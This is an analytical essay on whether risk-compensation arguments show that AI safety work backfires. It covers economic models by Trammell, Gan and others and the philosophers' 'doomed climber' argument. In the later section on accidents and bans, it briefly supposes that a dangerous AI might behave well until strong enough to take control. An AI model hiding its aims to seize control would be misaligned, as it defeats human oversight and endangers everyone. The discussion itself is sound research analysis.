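# Do Risk Compensation Arguments Against AI Safety Work Prove Too Much?

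## Risk compensation, and what it means for an argument to prove too much

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when an activity becomes safer or seems safer. Researchers have studied it mostly on the roads, where a driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. Some critics of AI safety work argue that developers and governments respond to this work by taking more risk, so the work does little good or does harm. Safety work here means work that makes an AI system less likely to cause catastrophe at a given level of capability and use. A common reply is that the critics' reasoning proves too much. Seat belts also make people feel safer, so the same reasoning would condemn seat belts, and if that conclusion is plainly false, the reasoning is flawed.

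Suppose a company trains a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the company adjusts the model toward the answers they preferred. The trained model follows instructions more reliably and gives dangerous answers less often. The company also has a stronger model, which it has kept back because it misbehaved too much to sell. The technique improves the stronger model's behaviour enough that the company releases it. This model is safer than it would have been without the technique, but without the technique the public would have had only the weaker model. Whether total risk fell depends on whether the technique removed more danger than the stronger model added, which cannot be determined just from knowing that the company reacted.

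### How much of the added safety people use up

In his 2000 Haddon Memorial Lecture, which surveyed risk compensation for injury-prevention workers, James Hedlund described the hypothesis that people "use up" additional safety through riskier actions. The offset is the share of the expected safety gain that they use up. An offset of 0 means that changed behaviour doesn't reduce the gain, and an offset of 1 means that it cancels the whole gain. If the offset is above 1, the safety measure increases total risk.

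The traffic researcher Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, wrote the relation as an equation:

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change in safety

The expected change is what an engineer would calculate by assuming that road users behave exactly as before. The feedback parameter f represents their reaction, and the offset is f with its sign reversed. Evans allowed for positive values of f, where people become more careful and the gain exceeds the engineer's figure. He suggested that fastening a seat belt might remind a driver that crashes happen. He also disliked the term "risk compensation" because it names a mechanism, when the data usually show only that the actual change differed from the expected one.

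Suppose that 100 people a year die in crashes on some road network, and that a new device halves the deaths per crash. If drivers behaved as before, deaths would fall to 50. But drivers feel safer, drive faster and crash 20 percent more often, so deaths fall only to 100 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 60. The device therefore saves 40 lives a year instead of 50, an offset of 10/50, or 20 percent. The device would increase deaths only if crashes more than doubled.

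A 20 percent rise in crashes gives a 20 percent offset only because the device halves the deaths per crash. If a device removes a share *e* of the deaths per crash, and crashes rise by a share *r*, the offset is *r*(1 − *e*)/*e*, and the device backfires once *r* exceeds *e*/(1 − *e*). Only the device varies in the table; the 100 deaths and the 20 percent rise in crashes stay the same.

| Cut in deaths per crash | Deaths if drivers change nothing | Deaths if crashes rise 20% | Offset | Rise in crashes above which the device backfires |
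|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 108 | 1.8 | 11% |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 90% | 10 | 12 | 0.02 | 900% |

So the same change in driving barely reduces the benefit of the most effective device but makes the least effective one do more harm than good. In practice, drivers would presumably react less to a less effective device, unless they overestimated how well it worked.

Overrating a safety measure is a separate problem, called false reassurance, in which perceived risk falls more than actual risk. Evans reports a study from 1972 that followed 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings for five years. Drivers hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the rate was still about twice as high after adjusting for use. Evans concluded that the paint had given pedestrians a sense of security that drivers'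 behavior did not justify. His claim about how safe pedestrians felt is a natural inference, but the counts do not measure it.

People who feel safer can also be right. In *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, Viscusi and Cavallo (1994) tested child-resistant cigarette lighters on 200 people. The participants believed the new lighters were safer, and the economists found no clear evidence that they overestimated the improvement. If a parent who judges the lighter's safety accurately leaves it on the table more often, that is risk compensation without false reassurance.

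A safety measure can also backfire without anyone making a mistake. Someone who stays off mountains because ropes break may take up climbing when good ropes arrive. His risk of dying in a climbing fall then rises from zero, even if he judged the ropes perfectly. Economists can reproduce this result in a formal model with a fully informed decision-maker. But an offset includes only the harm that the measure aimed to reduce, so it doesn't show whether people are better off overall. The climber, for example, also gets to climb. The economist David Henderson, writing on the economics website Econlib in 2023, recalled arguing at an early seminar on car-safety rules that if safer cars let people drive faster, the time they save is a benefit.

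### Crowding out and opportunity cost

Safety work can achieve less than hoped even if no one takes more risk. Suppose outside researchers build a tool for monitoring AI models, and a developer that was about to build its own cancels the project. The developer's model is no more capable and no safer than it would have been. This is crowding out, in which outside safety work replaces the developer's own. It may waste the outsiders' effort, but it gives the developer no reason to release a more dangerous model.

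Opportunity cost is the loss of a stronger safety measure because people adopted or pursued a weaker one instead. For example, a legislature might pass a reporting rule for AI companies and then be unwilling to pass the licensing law it would otherwise have passed. Even if the reporting rule works as intended, with an offset of 0, the public may be less safe than under the licensing law. This is because an offset is measured against having no safety measure, while an opportunity cost is measured against having a better one. A critic who shows that the reporting rule displaced the licensing law has made an important point, but hasn't shown that any company took more risk because of the rule.

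People can also change their behaviour after a safety measure for reasons other than feeling safer. Viscusi's *The Lulling Effect* (1984) notes that the child-resistant caps American regulators required on aspirin bottles from 1972 work provided that children's exposure to the drug does not rise. Exposure could rise if parents leave the caps off because they are hard to open. That would reduce the gain from the rule, just as careless driving can reduce the gain from a car safety rule, but the parents would be acting out of annoyance. Feedback training for chatbots is complicated for a different reason. It made them more useful as well as better behaved, so it may have advanced capability directly, whatever anyone felt about the risk.

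### The critic's argument in steps

In its simplest form the argument runs as follows.

1. The safety measure lowers the risk that people perceive in an activity.
2. People who perceive less risk respond with riskier action.
3. So the measure does not help.

Steps 1 and 2 are often true, but not always. Evans knew of no case in which road users had measurably reacted to a safety change they could not see, such as a reinforcing beam inside a car door. Even when both steps are true, step 3 does not follow from them. In the road example, drivers perceive less risk and drive worse, but the device still saves 40 people a year. To reach step 3, the critic must also assume, usually without saying so, that the added risk is at least as large as the risk the measure removed, which means an offset of 1 or more. The stronger conclusion that the measure does harm requires an offset above 1.

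Road safety researchers have disputed this premise since before the Second World War. In 1938 the psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks wrote that better brakes would not in themselves make driving any safer, because drivers soon learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin as before. A decade later the British statistician R. J. Smeed replied to this view. He thought there would nearly always be some tendency to compensate, but saw no reason why it should return accidents to exactly the old number. Since some measures would increase accidents and others would reduce them, he thought it sensible to choose the ones that reduced them.

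Henderson makes Smeed's point with the law of demand. When the price of something falls, people buy more of it, but the law doesn't imply that their total spending rises. If the price halves and purchases go up by 20 percent, spending falls by 40 percent. The road example works the same way, with deaths per crash in place of price. Evans thought it nearly impossible that something as prominent as a seat belt would leave behaviour entirely unchanged, but he called that observation little more than a truism and wrote that what matters is the size and sign of f.

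### What the objection can and cannot establish

The proves-too-much objection is another way to expose the gap in the critic's argument. Scott Alexander gives a popular account of it in *Slate Star Codex*'s *Proving Too Much* (2013). Someone argues that you cannot be an atheist because God's existence is impossible to disprove. You answer that Bigfoot's existence is equally impossible to disprove, so by the same reasoning you could not disbelieve in Bigfoot either. Alexander likes the technique because it lets you quickly reject a complicated argument without first untangling its premises.

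Philosophers have long objected to arguments on the grounds that they prove too much. In the eleventh century Anselm argued that God must exist, because God is by definition the greatest conceivable being and a being that exists is greater than one that does not. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. An 1879 logic textbook includes the maxim "he that proves too much, proves nothing". In *On Proving Too Much*, Moti Mizrahi (2013) urges people who raise the objection to consider whether they mean that the original argument has a false premise, that its premises give its conclusion less than conclusive support, or that its form is invalid.

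The right objection to the critic's three-step argument is that its form is invalid. If "seat belt" replaces "safety measure" in the argument, both premises could be true while seat belts still save lives. The conclusion therefore does not follow from the premises, either for seat belts or for AI.

If the critic adds the missing premise, the argument becomes valid, and the objector has to show that a premise is false. The evidence needed to do this depends on how the added premise is worded. If it is "People always use up at least all of the added safety," one seat belt law that saves lives is enough to refute it. Traffic data alone cannot refute the narrower premise that "AI developers will use up at least all of the added safety." Mizrahi's general scheme does not account for this difference. It infers that the original argument has a false premise because the parallel argument has one,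 which follows only if both arguments share that premise.

The objection can show that an argument has a flaw but not where the flaw is, as a commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out. Refuting an argument also leaves open whether its conclusion is true. Even if the seat belt comparison refutes the three steps, AI safety work could still backfire for other reasons. And the objection always depends on an analogy, as another commenter insisted, so anyone who raises it must be ready to defend the likeness between a motorist and an AI company.

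### Three ways to answer it

A critic can accept the unwelcome conclusions. Gwern's essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* discusses how the same valid argument can lead one person to accept its conclusion and another to reject a premise. For example, if it is wrong to eat dogs because they are intelligent and can suffer, then it seems wrong to eat pigs too. One reader gives up pork, while another decides that eating dogs must be fine. Logic alone does not settle which of them is right, because they began with different views about what is absurd. Accepting the conclusion is more plausible than it sounds in the case of road safety, since Sam Peltzman's well-known 1975 study concluded that American car-safety rules had not reduced deaths. But a critic who does this has to defend the same claim against the evidence from every field where people can see that they have become safer.

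Or the critic can add a premise that separates the cases. In the comments on Alexander's post, someone imagines a person who argues that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves, and who is then told that marriage must be wrong too, because some husbands beat their wives. Another commenter replies that a slave cannot leave. Adding that premise makes the argument better, and it took the objection to bring it out. For AI, the added premise might be that danger holds developers back far more than it does ordinary motorists, so developers have more room to respond when the danger shrinks. The critic would need evidence for such a premise. They would also need to check whether it counts against whatever they prefer to safety work, because a regulation or a pause might reassure people as well.

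The remaining answer is to weaken the conclusion from "the measure does not help" to "the measure helps less than its designers expect". Seat belts are not a counterexample to this version, and it is probably true of many measures, but it is no longer an argument against safety work in general. With an offset of 0.2, the device in the road example still saves 40 people a year, instead of the expected 50. That difference could change a decision when money is short, for instance if the device's price would be justified by saving 50 lives but not 40, or if another device at the same price would save 45.

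## How making AI safer could raise the risk of catastrophe: the economic model

Critics who say that AI safety work does harm have to explain why developers would respond by adding more risk than the work removes. In a model that the economist Philip Trammell published in 2024, a single AI developer judges the danger correctly but responds to safety work by choosing so much more capability that catastrophe becomes more likely. Trammell was writing about risk compensation in general, with AI as his running example.

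### The developer's choice

The model has two main quantities. S is the amount of safety work that people outside the company have done. C, for capability, stands for how powerful the company's AI is and how widely the company deploys it. The AI either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe, and the probability that it is safe is

P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. Trammell calls P the probability of survival. He sets C at zero for the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, so P is 1 there. P falls as C rises, and it falls more slowly when S is large.

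The developer gets a payoff of 0 if there is a catastrophe and C + k if there isn't, where k is how much the developer prefers life without AI to the catastrophe. Trammell measures C by its value to the developer, so each extra unit adds 1 to the payoff. The developer chooses C to maximise its expected payoff, which is exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

Raising C slightly increases the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and shrinks the first at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer does best where the two rates are equal:

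1/(C + k) = 1/S, so C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the developer takes no risk at all and sets C to 0. Otherwise, putting S − k in place of C in the survival formula gives

P = exp(−(1 − k/S))

Suppose k is 1. At S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and the probability of survival is about 0.61. Outside researchers then double S to 4. If the developer left C at 1, survival would rise to 0.78. But the developer now prefers C = 3, so survival falls to 0.47. The researchers expected survival to rise by 0.17, but it fell by 0.13, so the developer's response offset about 1.8 times the expected gain.

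Like the climber with good ropes, the developer has not made a mistake. Its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89 because it gains much more from AI if nothing goes wrong.

The result depends on the developer picking C after the outsiders finish their safety work. If the developer had committed to a level of C first, later safety work could only have helped. Trammell thinks both versions are partly true, because companies adjust their plans, but not instantly. He also assumes that the developer does no safety work of its own, so crowding out plays no part in the result.

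### Why the value of life without AI matters

If k is 0, the developer thinks life without AI is no better than catastrophe. The developer then sets C equal to S, so the probability of survival is exp(−1), or about 0.37, however much safety work anyone does, and the offset is exactly 1.

If k is negative, the developer thinks life without AI is worse than catastrophe, and safety work helps. With k = −1, the probability of survival rises from 0.22 at S = 2 to 0.29 at S = 4. Safety work backfires when k is positive, which Trammell considers the most plausible case.

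Safety work backfires only with a developer that has something to lose, because having something to lose is what makes the developer cautious in the first place. With k = 1 and S at or below 1, it builds nothing dangerous and survival is certain. As S rises above 1, the developer can gain more by taking risks, while the value of what it already has stays at 1. It therefore becomes less cautious, and its survival probability drops toward 0.37, the level for a developer with k = 0. A developer with a negative k starts out reckless, and safety work raises its survival probability toward the same number.

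### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell also explains the result with a shopping example. Suppose a government pays for research that makes carrots cheaper to grow. A shopper who buys carrots and potatoes will probably buy at least as many carrots as before. She may buy fewer potatoes if she considers the two vegetables nearly interchangeable, since carrots are now cheaper. But she may buy more potatoes if she likes a fixed ratio of the two in her stew, since she can now afford a bigger stew.

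The developer wants both capability and survival, but has to give up some of one to get more of the other. When S is 2, a survival probability of 0.61 allows a capability of 1. When S is 4, the same survival probability allows a capability of 2. Doubling safety work doubles the capability the developer can have at every level of survival, so at any given level, a small increase in capability reduces survival by half as much as before. In the analogy, survival corresponds to the potatoes. Trammell points out that a government that wanted more capability would do well to fund this kind of safety work.

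Henderson's point that a price cut need not raise total spending applies to this model. In the survival formula, C/S is the quantity of capability times its price in risk, which is what the developer "spends". In the example with k = 1, the price halves and the quantity triples from 1 to 3, so spending rises by half. Safety work backfires in this model if halving the price of capability makes the developer buy more than twice as much. With C = S − k, that happens whenever k is positive and the developer is building anything risky.

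Trammell argues that, under any reasonable formula for survival, safety work will tend to encourage the developer to choose more capability. Survival is already certain at C = 0, so safety work can only improve it at higher levels of C, which makes those levels more attractive. One reader objected that some useful AI poses no threat of catastrophe, so the survival curve should start out flat. Trammell replied with the formula P = 1 − C²/S, which is flat at the start. With k = 0, this formula gives a survival probability of 2/3 at every level of S, so the offset is still 1. With k = 1, safety work still backfires, since raising S from 5 to 16 lowers the survival probability from 0.80 to 0.75.

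But safety work can also be most effective at modest levels of capability. For example, a technique might make a company's current chatbot much safer but do nothing for the more powerful model it is holding back. This makes the chatbot more attractive relative to the powerful model, so the technique works more like a reduction in how much capability must be given up for a better chance of survival. Trammell's result depends on safety work helping at least as much with dangerous systems as with mild ones.

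### What a capability ceiling changes

So far the model lets C rise forever, which Trammell calls unrealistic. At any given time, a developer has a capability ceiling, which is the most it could usefully build or deploy even if safety were no concern. The ceiling exists because computing power costs money, customers only want so much, and nobody yet knows how to build the next system. Once the developer reaches it, the developer can't respond to further safety work by raising C.

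The table shows the example with k = 1, first without a ceiling and then with a ceiling of 3.

| Safety work S | C without a ceiling | Survival without a ceiling | C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival with a ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

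With a ceiling, survival is U-shaped. It falls until S reaches 4, then rises, and exceeds its value at S = 2 once S is above 6. So the offset depends on where safety work starts and how far it goes. It is 1.8 from S = 2 to S = 4. From S = 4 to S = 8 it is 0, because the developer is stuck at the ceiling. From S = 2 to S = 8 it is about 0.7, because survival rises from 0.61 to 0.69, whereas it would have risen to 0.88 if the developer had not reacted.

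Trammell's real-world example is the aeroplane. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are today. The first safety improvements therefore led to more crashes, because they got people to fly. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary travel, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. Airlines did not offset this by flying more recklessly, because even the most reckless flying would save passengers little more than some minutes and a few dollars. The example is a little loose because it switches from total crashes to crashes per flight. Total crashes could keep rising while each flight got safer, if people flew often enough.

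The ceiling also limits how bad the backfire can get, because people will take large risks for a technology only if it offers a lot compared with life without it. The lowest point of the U is exp(−M/(M + k)), where M is the ceiling. With k = 1, that point is 0.47 for a ceiling of 3 and 0.91 for a ceiling of 0.1. In the second case, safety work can never push the risk above 9 percent.

### Trammell's two conditions

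Trammell concludes that safety work should typically backfire if two conditions hold. First, life without the technology must be better than the catastrophe, so k must be positive. Second, the developer must be far below its capability ceiling, so it would gain a great deal by going further if safety were no concern.

The developer has to be *far* below the ceiling for safety work to backfire, although in the table safety work backfires until the developer hits the ceiling. Trammell finds that sudden switch suspicious. Near a real ceiling, the last improvements in capability are worth almost nothing to the developer but could still add danger, so the developer has little reason to pursue them when safety improves. Still, he expects that the developer would always respond at least slightly.

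His thought experiment for the second condition compares heroin with alcohol. Users seem to find heroin more enjoyable, but far fewer people use it, apparently because it is so dangerous. If chemists made heroin as safe as alcohol, he thinks more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does today and many more than heroin does now. These estimates are guesses, but the example shows how danger could hold people far below the ceiling.

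Trammell also considers a developer that misjudges the danger because it always believes there is twice as much safety work as there really is. With k = 1, when S rises from 2 to 4, this developer raises C from 3 to 7, and survival falls from 0.22 to 0.17. It is in far more danger than the well-informed developer, but safety work backfires for both for the same reason. The direction of the effect can change if the developer misjudges how much each *addition* to safety work achieves. If it overestimates every new advance by more than the last, safety work can backfire even when k is 0.

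Trammell shows that a backfire is possible, but he says that compensation is probably only partial in most cases. He notes that when researchers have studied safety measures, they have usually found that the measures reduced risk at least somewhat. He says this is because the conditions for a backfire often fail, especially the second, and because people take time to react, so a safety measure reduces risk in the meantime. The delay also makes the long-run effect hard to see. A researcher who notices no change in deployment a month after publishing a safety paper has learned very little about that effect.

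He does not claim to know how large the effect is for AI. When readers worried that others would take the model as proof of a serious problem, he added a statement that it was not obvious to him whether the problem was serious. He guessed that safety concerns were not yet holding developers far below their ceiling but might later.

### When other people bear the cost

In Trammell's basic model, the developer bears all the damage from a catastrophe, as judged by its own standards. A real company may collect most of the profit from an AI system and bear only a small part of the damage. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley problem". If a system is very badly aligned, so that it often fails to act as its developer intends, even a selfish company will not deploy it, because the company would suffer too. If the system is very well aligned,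 the company deploys it and little goes wrong. Between these extremes, the company benefits from deploying the system but society is worse off. Alignment work therefore does harm if it moves a system into this middle range and no further.

Suppose that deploying a system brings society immediate gains of $50 billion, of which the developer gets $10 billion. A catastrophe would later cost society $1 trillion, of which the developer would bear $20 billion. The developer will deploy if the chance of catastrophe is below 50 percent, but society gains only if it is below 5 percent. If alignment work cuts the chance from 60 to 30 percent, the developer deploys a system it would otherwise have held back, and the public faces a 30 percent risk that it did not face before. If alignment work cuts the chance to 3 percent, the developer also deploys, but society gains overall.

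Even then, the risk of catastrophe has risen from zero to 3 percent, so the alignment work backfired even though it was worth doing. To show that safety work leaves people worse off, a critic must also argue that the developer accepts risks the public would refuse. Guest and colleagues give a plausible reason to believe this.

They assume the developer has a fairly accurate idea of the danger, and they treat a false sense of security as a separate problem. They add that the valley can also appear before deployment, when a company decides whether to start or continue training a dangerous system. Yet they call alignment efforts extremely valuable. They list four ways such efforts could increase risk, ordered roughly by expected harm, and the valley comes third. They think measures such as licensing could deal with these problems well enough to make public support for alignment work highly beneficial.

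### Competing developers

A company with rivals has another reason to turn safety gains into capability, because a better product may win the market. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore this with an interactive model. Each company chooses a point on a curve showing the best performance it can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. But the companies then move along the new curve toward higher performance and more risk. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app, says competition can eliminate the whole benefit.

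This model also has a ceiling, a level of performance that companies find too costly to exceed. If companies are already at that level, any safety improvement reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation draws the uncomfortable conclusion that safety improvements may be most useful when companies don't care much about safety, because such companies are already going as fast as they can. Companies that care somewhat are holding back, and a small improvement may just encourage them to speed up.

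The modellers disagree with Trammell about how seriously to take the possibility of a backfire. In their model, total risk can rise only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. They consider both assumptions restrictive and a backfire highly unlikely in practice. Their main worry is an offset close to 1. Trammell derives a backfire with only one developer, under conditions he finds fairly natural. The disagreement is partly about whether safety advances tend to carry over to much more powerful systems, which economic theory alone cannot settle.

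Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked a related question about computing power. Suppose that computing power becomes cheaper for everyone, and developers can spend it on either safety or performance. Will disaster become less likely? In their model, each developer's performance and safety are

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

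where safety is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. The parameters α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The parameter θ measures how much harder it is to make a high-performing system safe. For identical developers, the paper's first result is that the probability of avoiding disaster rises with the price of computing power if and only if θ > α/β.

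To see where the condition comes from, suppose that a developer doubles both kinds of spending. Its safety is then multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, the multiplier is about 0.71, so the system becomes less safe. If θ is 0.5 instead, the multiplier is about 1.19 and the system becomes safer. The researchers could not solve the model algebraically, so they computed the outcome for many combinations of parameters. The result is a strong pattern across those combinations, but it has not been proved as a theorem.

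The result concerns cheaper computing power and does not directly predict the effect of safety research. It applies more closely to something like a grant of computing time for safety work, which a company can use to free up its own machines for other purposes. Jensen and colleagues also found that a small subsidy to one developer can reduce safety, while a sufficiently large one can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to skimp on safety. Safety therefore follows another U-shape as the subsidy grows, but this relies on the assumption that the prize for winning is fixed. If a better system were worth more even without rivals, the leader would still have a reason to keep improving its system's performance.

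Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its competitor often raises the risk of catastrophe, because the competitor cuts back on safety to keep up.

### Models from 2026

The models described so far mostly show which direction the effect could go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates its size for one invented scenario. In it, three labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research, while its safety spending stays fixed. At the starting point, the labs use half their computing power for capability research, the race takes 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

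Gan then makes safety research 25 percent more productive. If the labs kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. Instead they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, the labs' response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain, an offset of around 0.3, so safety research always helps.

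The offset is modest partly because these labs start close to their limit and have little room to react. Even if they put every available machine into capability research, the race would take 14.6 months instead of 18, and the original probability of catastrophe would rise only from 75 to 81 percent. Trammell's second condition therefore fails.

Gan also considers labs that all follow a common rule, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. These labs spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research and take 69 months. When safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, their probability of catastrophe falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent, even though they speed up a little. Trammell's conditions might lead one to expect the probability to rise instead, because these labs seem to be holding back as much as anyone could.

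The explanation may be that the labs lose very little by going slowly. Gan assumes that each month of delay reduces the value of finishing by 0.25 percent, so taking 69 months instead of 18 reduces it by only about 12 percent. Trammell measures capability by what it is worth to the developer, and by that measure the slow labs are not far below their ceiling. How strongly a lab will respond to safety work therefore depends less on its speed than on what it would gain by going faster.

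Gan's figures are illustrative. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed other inputs or chose them to fit the scenario. The model also leaves out the revenue that labs earn from customers during the race. The offset of 0.3 shows that partial compensation is possible even in a fierce race, but it is not an estimate for real companies.

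In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms developing AI, each able to change its speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, but above it a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. The firms race if the danger above the threshold is low, but if it is high, they both slow down to keep pace with the threshold, even without an agreement or government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

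Suppose the danger is the same however far the firms exceed the threshold. Both firms' profits grow by 4 percent a year if they race. The threshold rises at half their top speed, so profits grow by 2 percent a year if they keep pace with it. Racing together therefore adds 2 percentage points to their annual growth. If the chance of disaster while racing is 3 percent a year, they do better by keeping pace, and they face no risk. If someone reduces that chance to 1 percent, they do better by racing and now face a risk of 1 percent a year, which is the kind of backfire Trammell describes.

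Safety work could instead raise the threshold faster. If the threshold rose at 90 percent of the firms' top speed, profits could grow by 3.6 percent a year with no danger. Racing would add only 0.4 points, which would not be worth even a 1 percent chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours restraint more generally, although it never completely rules out a race. This kind of safety work reduces the profit firms give up by being careful, while work that makes recklessness less deadly can tempt them into a race. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, since a single technique could do both.

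A few researchers have begun to study such races in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices raise the chance that the winner suffers a setback, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models. The original experimenters varied the maximum chance of a setback across three groups, which is roughly what a test of risk compensation would need to do. However, their main findings were about how players reacted to their opponents and to falling behind, and they had not registered those analyses in advance. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

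## Two arguments that safety work on AI does harm

Economic models show how safety work could backfire, but most of the people who built them don't claim that it does. Two arguments go further. In *AI Safety* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that if AI is bound to fail at some point, safety measures do harm by letting it become more powerful first. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues more narrowly that solving the safety problems company leaders can see brings forward the release of systems with problems they can't see.

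### The doomed rock climber

You are watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks you for chalk to help her climb higher. The chalk won't stop her from falling eventually. If she falls now she will break a few bones, but if she falls from higher up she may die. So it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk.

Cappelen and colleagues think that AI safety work may be like the chalk. They set out the argument in four premises:

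1. *Certain failure.* We are sure that a safety failure will happen.
2. *Getting worse.* The more power we expect AI to have at its first failure, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* We expect AI to have more power at its first failure if we provide safety than if we don't.
4. *Common decency.* We shouldn't do something if we expect things to go worse as a result.

Here, a failure is an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. Premises 2 and 3 concern expectations, so the argument allows for some luck. A climber who falls off the cliff might land on spikes or on a pillow, but a higher fall is still worse on average.

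If developers were going to keep making a system more powerful anyway, a safety measure that postpones the first failure means the system is more powerful when it fails. The argument doesn't depend on anyone taking more risk because they feel safer, but risk compensation would strengthen it, since developers who felt safer might also move faster.

The philosophers present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must decide which premise to give up.

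Premise 2 is the most doubtful. A footnote gives the more careful version, that ranking *actions* by expected height of fall gives the same order as ranking them by expected badness. The premise sounds like the truism that higher falls hurt more, but that truism isn't enough to establish it. Given premise 3, it amounts to saying that the world will be worse if we provide safety. When someone shared the paper on LessWrong, a commenter asked whether it was just assuming the conclusion. That is a little harsh, because the philosophers do defend the premise against objections.

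### The first failure and the whole outcome

One can accept that safety makes the first failure worse but judge it by its consequences as a whole. Cappelen and colleagues call this kind of reply "holism". They illustrate one version with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. You should obviously save the village, and the philosophers agree. In this case safety makes the first disaster larger but the world better, so premise 3 is true and premise 2 is false.

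The climber's fall ends her climb, but an AI failure that killed 10,000 people would end AI development only if companies or governments then decided to stop. If they repaired the system and carried on, the later, larger failure could still happen, and preventing the first one would simply have saved 10,000 lives.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that we can't be as sure of future AI disasters as we are of the three attacks. Perhaps the destruction of the village would lead the town to protect itself. If so, leaving the village undefended would lose 2,000 lives but could save more. It would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the attack on the town by more than about 7 percentage points, or the chance of both later attacks by more than about half a point. When later disasters are much larger than the first, even a weak warning can save more lives than the first disaster takes. This is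 the best case for the climber argument, but it depends on how people react to accidents, and none of the four premises covers that.

Two of the three philosophers address that question in a companion paper, *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2025). The paper describes four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems arrive, their goals might not lead them to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable the ones whose goals would. For people who place their hopes in a ban, the paper recommends using AI accidents to win support for one.

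Sterri and Skjelbred, replying in *Automation and Its Discontents*, accept that preventing accidents might make a ban less likely, but they doubt that accidents would do much to bring one about. After a small accident, companies can say they have found a technical fault and will fix it, and after a very large one, it may be too late to act. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was strong enough to take control, so there may be no earlier accident to prompt a ban. They also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary.

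Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they want to make use of accidents, not cause them. They add that their proposal doesn't support allowing accidents either, in the morally relevant sense of knowingly failing to prevent one when people would ordinarily expect you to help. This defence isn't available for the climber argument, because there the conclusion is that you should withhold help you could give.

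Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about jobs lost to AI to build support for a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also point out that any country that refused to join a ban could expect faster economic growth. This would also be true of a ban that followed an accident.

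Another kind of holist thinks a serious first failure could teach us more than a mild one. The climber might ignore a minor fall but change her approach after breaking an ankle. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if providing safety is wrong for one climb, the same reasoning makes it wrong for every climb. But this treats the climbs as separate, and the holist's point is that one fall affects the next climb. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues consider the possibility that the first failure with safety would be bad enough to end all climbing for good, while the first failure without it would be too mild to do so. They call this somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it. If only large accidents lead people to stop, the case for allowing small ones is much weaker.

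They also argue that safety work could bring a final catastrophe sooner. If AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which will speed up the development of dangerous systems. This *is* risk compensation by investors, and it would need its own evidence. It also reverses the original worry, which was that safety would delay the disaster.

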